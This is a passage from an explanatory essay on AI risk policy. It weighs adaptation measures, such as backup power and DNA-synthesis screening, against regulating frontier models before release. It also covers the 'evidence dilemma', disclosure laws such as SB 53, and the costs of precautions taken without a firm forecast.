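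- **Remedy** limits the damage after an attack has succeeded. Hospitals can keep backup power, cities can practise restarting the grid, and compensation schemes can spread the losses.

Their main reason is that control over developers weakens with time. They cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that amount. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Rules that targeted a fixed level of capability would eventually apply to thousands of small companies and to individuals. Safeguards also fail when someone steals a model's weights, or cheaply retrains a published model to remove its safeguards.

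Adaptation still involves forecasting. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies, forecasts and assesses risks, chooses responses, then carries them out and measures how well they work. But a vague forecast is often enough for the first step. Two American research agencies began paying for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws, and it hardly mattered which model would do it or when. Backup power helps whether an outage is caused by an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary attack or a storm. In biology, Goemans and colleagues cite an American policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers with strong screening. This blocks a physical step that an attacker would need, whichever model gave the advice.

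The measures that need the least precise forecast often need the earliest start, because they can take years to put in place. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. In the lead-time table, a measure that takes two years has to start when the ability is at 3% of the dangerous level, or at 13% if the ability doubles at the slower rate. Governments therefore have to pay for such measures before there is much evidence of the danger.

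Some adaptations can also fail in ways that are hard to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of widespread job losses, which could cause political instability that would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. They also point out that AI's part in a harm is often indirect, so people may not recognise the problem in time to start the cycle.

### Acting before the evidence is in

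*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments should regulate frontier models before deployment. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release or even for some time afterwards. The paper also argues that it is hard to stop people from misusing a released model and that capabilities spread quickly. It recommends safety standards, registration and reporting, and powers to enforce the rules. The standards would include risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny and continued monitoring.

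On this view, unpredictability is a reason to regulate sooner. The argument is strong where the first harm can't be undone. Developers can't recall published weights the way they can withdraw an online service, and a released pathogen can spread before anyone files an incident report. Every tool that responds after the event depends on society surviving the first failure in good enough shape to learn from it.

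The argument gives weaker support to tests before release in particular. If a developer can miss abilities, the tests that a regulator requires can miss them too. Anderljung and colleagues include monitoring after release partly for this reason, so their premise supports controls at every stage.

Precautions taken without a forecast also have drawbacks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first, so the restrictions had presumably delayed some of that work too. Bernardi and colleagues point out that limiting what a model knows about viruses may hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease.

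A simple calculation shows how little forecasting a precaution may need. It is worth its cost $c$ if it would prevent a loss $L$ that otherwise has probability $p$, and

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If the precaution costs $200 million and the loss would be $100 billion, the precaution is worth buying when the probability of the loss exceeds 0.2%. Officials don't have to predict when the loss would happen or which ability would cause it. But someone could use the same formula to justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough loss. If the loss were $100 trillion, the threshold would fall to two in a million, and no evidence could show an official whether the true probability is above or below that.

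Policymakers can act on weak evidence, or wait for stronger evidence and risk acting too late. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Sudden jumps in capability make waiting more dangerous, because the evidence of an ability can appear at the same time as the ability itself.

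Singer and colleagues present SB 53's disclosure rules as a partial solution, with government bodies checking what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Disclosure rules make sense for risks that build up through visible incidents, since they cost little and lawmakers can easily change them. They give much less protection against a first incident that is itself catastrophic. OpenAI has since called for more than disclosure, with Lehane (2026) asking Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Such rules would avoid the weaknesses of compute as a measure, but if they apply only after a test has found the capability, they would come too late to protect the weights during training.

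Another option is to presume that each new frontier model is dangerous and relax the restrictions when evidence allows. OpenAI did something like this when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" without proof. An unnecessary precaution delays a model by some months, whereas wrongly declaring a model safe could cause permanent harm. But the presumption needs a way to end, and for some risks nobody has found one. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, left it unclear whether the risk was high or low, so restrictions that depended on a clear answer would still be in place.
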